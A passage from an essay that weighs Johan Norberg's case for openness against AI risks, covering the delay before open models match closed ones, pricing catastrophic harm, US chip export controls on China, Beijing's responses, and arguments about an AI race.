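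Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January that can break into a type of server many hospitals use. The hospitals need five months to replace those servers, so they finish on 1 June. If Epoch's estimate holds, an open model with the same ability arrives in July, or by 1 August at the latest, which is at least a month after the hospitals finish. If the delay is four months, the bottom of AISI's range, the open model arrives on 1 May and the hospitals are exposed for a month. With Raschka's figure of three months, they are exposed for two months.

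This example optimistically assumes that the hospitals start on the first day. If the company needs six weeks to discover what its model can do, and the hospitals take another month to find the money, they finish in mid-August, too late under every one of these estimates. If the company warned them before the release, they would regain that time. The delay doesn't guarantee safety either, since criminals sometimes trick closed models into helping them. The Decoder's report on the AISI study notes that open models cost much less to run, so attacks become cheaper once the open model arrives.

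Ball's answer is to make society harder to attack, partly with the help of open models. Norberg's principles suggest the same answer, with many defenders trying different methods and copying whatever works. The plan is reasonable for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in days, but much weaker for biology. Scientists could not start on the Pfizer vaccine that Norberg praises until they knew which virus they were fighting. It then took about eleven months from design to first approval, which was extraordinarily fast but still longer than any of these delays.

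### Can a price cover a harm that nobody can undo?

In the 2021 interview, one of the hosts, thinking of communism and fascism, asked Norberg whether the free exchange of ideas was always good. Norberg conceded that awful ideas spread as fast as good ones, and that people can then put them into practice "on an industrial scale". He defended openness by arguing that the worst ideologies are reactions against it. This may be true of ideologies, but the defence doesn't apply to instructions for making a pathogen, which work regardless of the reader's ideology.

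Norberg's other concession was about climate change. He does not want governments to choose between wind turbines, ethanol and nuclear power, but he does want them to price carbon, so that everyone who causes the harm has a reason to look for ways to reduce it. He therefore accepts that a government may restrain an open market when one person's activity harms others. He has not applied this principle to AI, but it extends easily to everyday harms such as fraud. A developer that had to pay for part of the damage, or insure against it, would have a reason to make its model harder to abuse, and the government would not have to tell it how.

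Catastrophic harm is harder to price. Suppose releasing a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A fair charge would be $100 million, but if the chance were one in a million, it would be only $1 million. Nobody can yet tell those two cases apart, so a regulator could set the charge a hundred times too high or too low. No AI start-up could pay for the damage if the disaster happened.

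Climate damage is partly irreversible too, since much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries. A carbon price can still work because each tonne adds only a little to the harm and governments can raise the price as they learn more. Releasing a dangerous model is a single decision, and raising the charge afterwards does not bring the weights back. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a limit works better than a price when going slightly too far would do severe damage. A few abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, seem to fit that description, though most of the things open models do don't.

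For those few abilities, the limit could be a delay, with developers keeping the weights private until defenders have had time to prepare. Ball opposes a ban on open models and thinks one would be impossible anyway, but he accepts that some models may one day be too dangerous to release. He also suggests that closed developers could publish their older models, which would make the delay normal business practice.

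Norberg would have good reason to be suspicious, because whoever decides which models are too dangerous holds the kind of veto that he blames for stopping innovation in the past. Established companies would lobby to use it against cheaper rivals. A rule based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of who built it, would reduce that risk but not remove it. The delay would also make hospitals and researchers wait longer for useful tools. But the developer could still publish the weights if the fear turned out to be groundless, and could not recall them if it published too early.

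## What does the argument imply for chip export controls and the US–China AI race?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but a government can restrict the chips needed to train the next one. The United States has restricted chip exports to China in this way since October 2022. These export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring a technology abroad, are meant to leave Chinese companies short of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

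### What Norberg has said about technology and China

Norberg comes closest to this subject in *The Real Threat Is an Isolated China* (2025), an essay for Reason magazine. He concedes to the hawks that a committed free trader might now let governments vet Chinese investments, avoid depending on China for any single resource, and deny it "the most sensitive technologies". But he objects to members of Donald Trump's new team who wanted to separate the two economies and impose "harsh technology restrictions". He thinks these steps would make everything that worries people about China much worse.

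His evidence in the essay is mostly about consumer goods. He cites an estimate that a rise of one percentage point in imports from China cut American consumer prices by 1.9 per cent, saving a typical household about $1,500 a year, and notes that China received only 1.3 per cent of the price of an iPhone 7. These are good reasons not to tax phones, but they have little bearing on AI chips, which Washington restricts for military reasons. Advanced chips could count as one of the "most sensitive technologies", or the restrictions on them could count as "harsh".

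Norberg's more general historical warning is that great societies often bring on their own decline by building walls to protect their dominance, according to the IMF's summary of the podcast *Johan Norberg on What Makes and Breaks Golden Eras* (2026).

Two of Norberg's other arguments bear on chips, though he made both about trade and growth in general. In the 2021 podcast interview, he mentioned a poll in which a large majority of Americans would happily eliminate a thousand foreign jobs to protect one American job. If the trading partner feels the same way, two thousand jobs disappear to protect two. He called this "mutually assured economic destruction". In 2025, he told HumanProgress that he found it hard to imagine one part of the world speeding ahead of the rest, because people who are open to ideas can now imitate them faster than before.

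### How the controls work

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. He later called the method "small yard, high fence", or strict limits on a narrow range of goods. The rules of 7 October 2022 stopped sales to China of leading AI chips and the tools to make them. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that the restrictions were broad from the start, since they covered the whole supply chain for AI chips.

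Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them, so an export rule for American companies alone would not have covered the factories. The rule therefore binds any manufacturer that uses specified American software or technology, as Farrell and Newman explain in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, and every maker of advanced chips uses some.

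Officials have to define an "advanced" chip with numerical limits, and Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. The 2022 rule restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained on it. Washington restricted the H800 too in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, a much slower chip with enough memory to be useful for running models. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to advanced memory and more chipmaking tools.

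Trump has gone back and forth on chip exports to China. His Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, then let them resume in the summer of 2025 (Phenomenal World, 2025). That December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). The department now decides on each licence separately, according to *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

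In January 2026 Trump also imposed a 25 per cent import duty on advanced chips bound for China. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) says the duty applies if the chipmaker doesn't invest in American factories. If the H200 endangers national security, the duty does not reduce that danger, so it makes more sense as industrial policy. Norberg's principles would count against it even if he accepted a ban on the same chip.

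The United States still bars sales of the best chips to China. In 2026 the administration also restricted sales to Chinese companies operating outside mainland China, a policy that *Demystifying America’s Chips War With China* (Daily Caller News Foundation) defends. In *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the economist George Magnus expects even tighter rules.

### Do the controls hold China back?

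China is short of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, and China 4.6 million. The American ones are also better on average. Feith, whose testimony *AI American Dream* favours strict controls, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the American figure. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage as their main constraint. Observers cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War controls, report that Chinese chipmakers face equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips.

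Chinese developers have built good models despite a shortage of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese compute, but attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to expect more of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of that rate in practice, about 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is less than 1 per cent of the number of accelerators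 that CSIS attributes to China, though many of those are weaker and they are spread among many owners. CSIS thinks the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place.

The controls can still be useful. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since a laboratory must run many experiments to find a better algorithm. Companies then need chips to serve their customers. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out in an issue brief that controls could limit how widely China uses advanced AI even if it builds or copies the models. The controls therefore do more to slow China's research and use of AI than to stop it from training any particular model.

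Norberg's claim about short leads needs a similar distinction, because it fits AI models better than chip factories. Ideas spread through papers and downloadable models, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Chip factories are much harder to copy. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, took this as proof of progress despite the restrictions, but TSMC had been mass-producing chips of that class since 2018. Magnus says China has spent more than $150 billion on becoming a leader in chips and still lags behind.

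Critics say the controls will force China to build its own chip industry. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that they have already sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues more generally that countries respond to controls by creating replacements. Magnus disagrees about the cause, arguing that Beijing has wanted its own chips since the 1990s and that American policy only "underlines" decisions it had already taken. Both sides may be partly right. The government wanted independence long before 2022, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and losing access to the best of them gave those companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

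Norberg would have trouble using the critics' argument. An American ban on selling chips to China protects Huawei in much the same way as a Chinese ban on buying them would. If that protection turns Huawei into a world leader, it will be a success for infant-industry policy, which Norberg says does not work. His theory predicts that a country cut off from the best foreign goods will fall behind, which is the aim of the controls. He would do better to argue that the controls hurt both countries.

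Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to insist there was "no evidence" of it. On 1 December 2026, he testified under oath to members of Congress and, according to the committee's senior Democrat, acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China. *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026) reports that he gave few details. The headline of *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) goes further than the transcript it quotes, in which Huang says he has seen reports of smuggling and does not deny it. Smuggling also shows that the controls have some effect, since nobody would take the risk for chips they could easily buy.

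### Has China retaliated?

Norberg's example of the thousand jobs does not fully apply to export controls. A tariff on foreign cars harms foreign workers as a side effect, but a country withholds AI chips from a rival in order to harm it, so an American official will not see China's losses as a reason against the controls. Only the warning that the rival will respond still applies.

China's most effective response has involved minerals. In 2025 it restricted exports of critical minerals to America, as Sobolik recounts in *Bankrolling Our Own Downfall*. Trump and Xi agreed a truce that October, and Trump allowed the H200 sales in December. Beijing could reasonably conclude that pressure works, though the timing doesn't prove that the mineral restrictions led Trump to allow the sales. In June 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, China put 10 American firms on its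 export control list and barred nearly 50 from government contracts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The missing half of Trump’s AI strategy* (2026).

The newest Chinese measure fits the pattern less well. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

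China may have written the draft as much to protect its AI models, which others now want to copy, as to retaliate against America. If it had wanted only to punish America, it would probably not have left American users free to reach the models online. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Protecting the models would fit the argument in *Peak Human* that people who rise through innovation later try to guard their position.

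The exemption protects what DeepSeek and Moonshot have already published, which Beijing could not take back anyway. A new model might still need a licence, and even a simple licence gives officials a veto. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that the country's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

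In the New Statesman, Lind objects that *The Capitalist Manifesto* ignores countries that exploit their partners' openness while protecting their own firms. If Magnus is right that China intends to replace Nvidia whatever America does, American restraint will do less to open China's market than Norberg's example suggests.

### When relative power matters

Trade can enrich both sides and still endanger one of them. Adam Smith, the founder of free-trade economics, accepted this in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He admitted that England's Navigation Acts, which reserved much of its trade for English ships, were bad for commerce, but he defended them because defence is "of much more importance than opulence". Their main target was the Dutch Republic, one of Norberg's examples of a golden age and, in Smith's view, the only naval power that could threaten England.

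The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A country's benefit from a deal is V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose a sale of chips is worth 1 to America and 3 to China. America's benefit is then 1 − 2k, so it should sell only if k is below 0.5. The value of k is close to zero for toys and very high for missiles.

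The risk of retaliation strengthens the case for selling. Suppose that if America refuses to sell, China withholds minerals, which lowers America's payoff by 1 and leaves China's unchanged. Refusing is then worth −1 − k, where k is the weight America places on relative power, and selling is better whenever k is below 2. Norberg's warning about retaliation should therefore matter even to someone who cares a great deal about relative power.

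The right value of k for chips depends on what AI will soon be able to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares future AI to a "country of geniuses in a data center" and told the World Economic Forum that shipping the chips would be a big mistake, according to Brussels Report. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from export controls, but that does not make him wrong. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* took the other side in February 2026 because progress seemed to have plateaued. That premise no longer holds, so the case for controls is now stronger.

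Norberg's headline suggests the reply that k is not fixed. China has more to lose from a war if it depends on foreign chips, so isolating it gives it less reason to hold back. This is plausible, but Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

Norberg already makes an exception to open trade for the most sensitive technologies, so the dispute is about how far that exception should extend. The UnPopulist's *A Trade War Will Exacerbate the Chinese Threat* argues for aiming sanctions at China's military instead of its economy. That is difficult with chips, because the same H200 can help design a weapon or translate a document, and its owner can rent it to anyone. An exception for military uses could therefore cover every advanced AI chip. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that American controls have spread from a narrow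 set of technologies to large parts of the chip and computing industries.

The security argument also supports some subsidies. Bown and Wang (2024) call the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside about $39 billion for factories, a primary tool of American industrial policy. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours free markets, but its *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy* credits the act with attracting large private investment and giving America the capacity to make high-end chips, which it had lacked completely. Investment does not guarantee profit, as China's idle shipyards showed. But a country guarding against a blockade of Taiwan does not need its factories to be the cheapest in the world, and Norberg himself wants to avoid depending on China for any single resource.

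The Trump administration has exempted much of the AI supply chain from its tariffs. In *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*, Thompson jokes that a secret free trader in the White House could hardly have designed a better demonstration of the benefits of free trade. The AI boom began before the tariffs, so we can't assume the exemptions caused it, but even a protectionist government chose freer trade for the industry in which it most wanted to lead.

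### The race as an argument against regulation

Many people who share Norberg's dislike of regulation argue against it by pointing to China. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Officials use the same argument to keep chips from China, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

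The idea of a US–China AI race fits poorly with Norberg's views. In 2021 he cited the reaction to China as an example of zero-sum thinking, in which people see the country progressing rapidly and assume they must be losing. He therefore could not treat every Chinese advance as an American defeat. He could still fear what Xi's government would do with powerful AI, because that is a fear of a dictatorship and not of another country's success.

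The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) denies that the AI race has a finish line and says the theory of superintelligence has been "debunked", which is far too confident. Its better argument comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that great powers gained more from spreading a new technology through their economies than from inventing it first. This finding is close to Norberg's account of copying, and it gives a country less reason to skip safety tests to gain a few months' lead.

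Andreessen's premise doesn't clearly support his conclusion either. If the greatest danger is China getting ahead, the US government has a strong reason to inspect how well AI companies guard their models, since a stolen model would give China the benefit of chips it could not buy.
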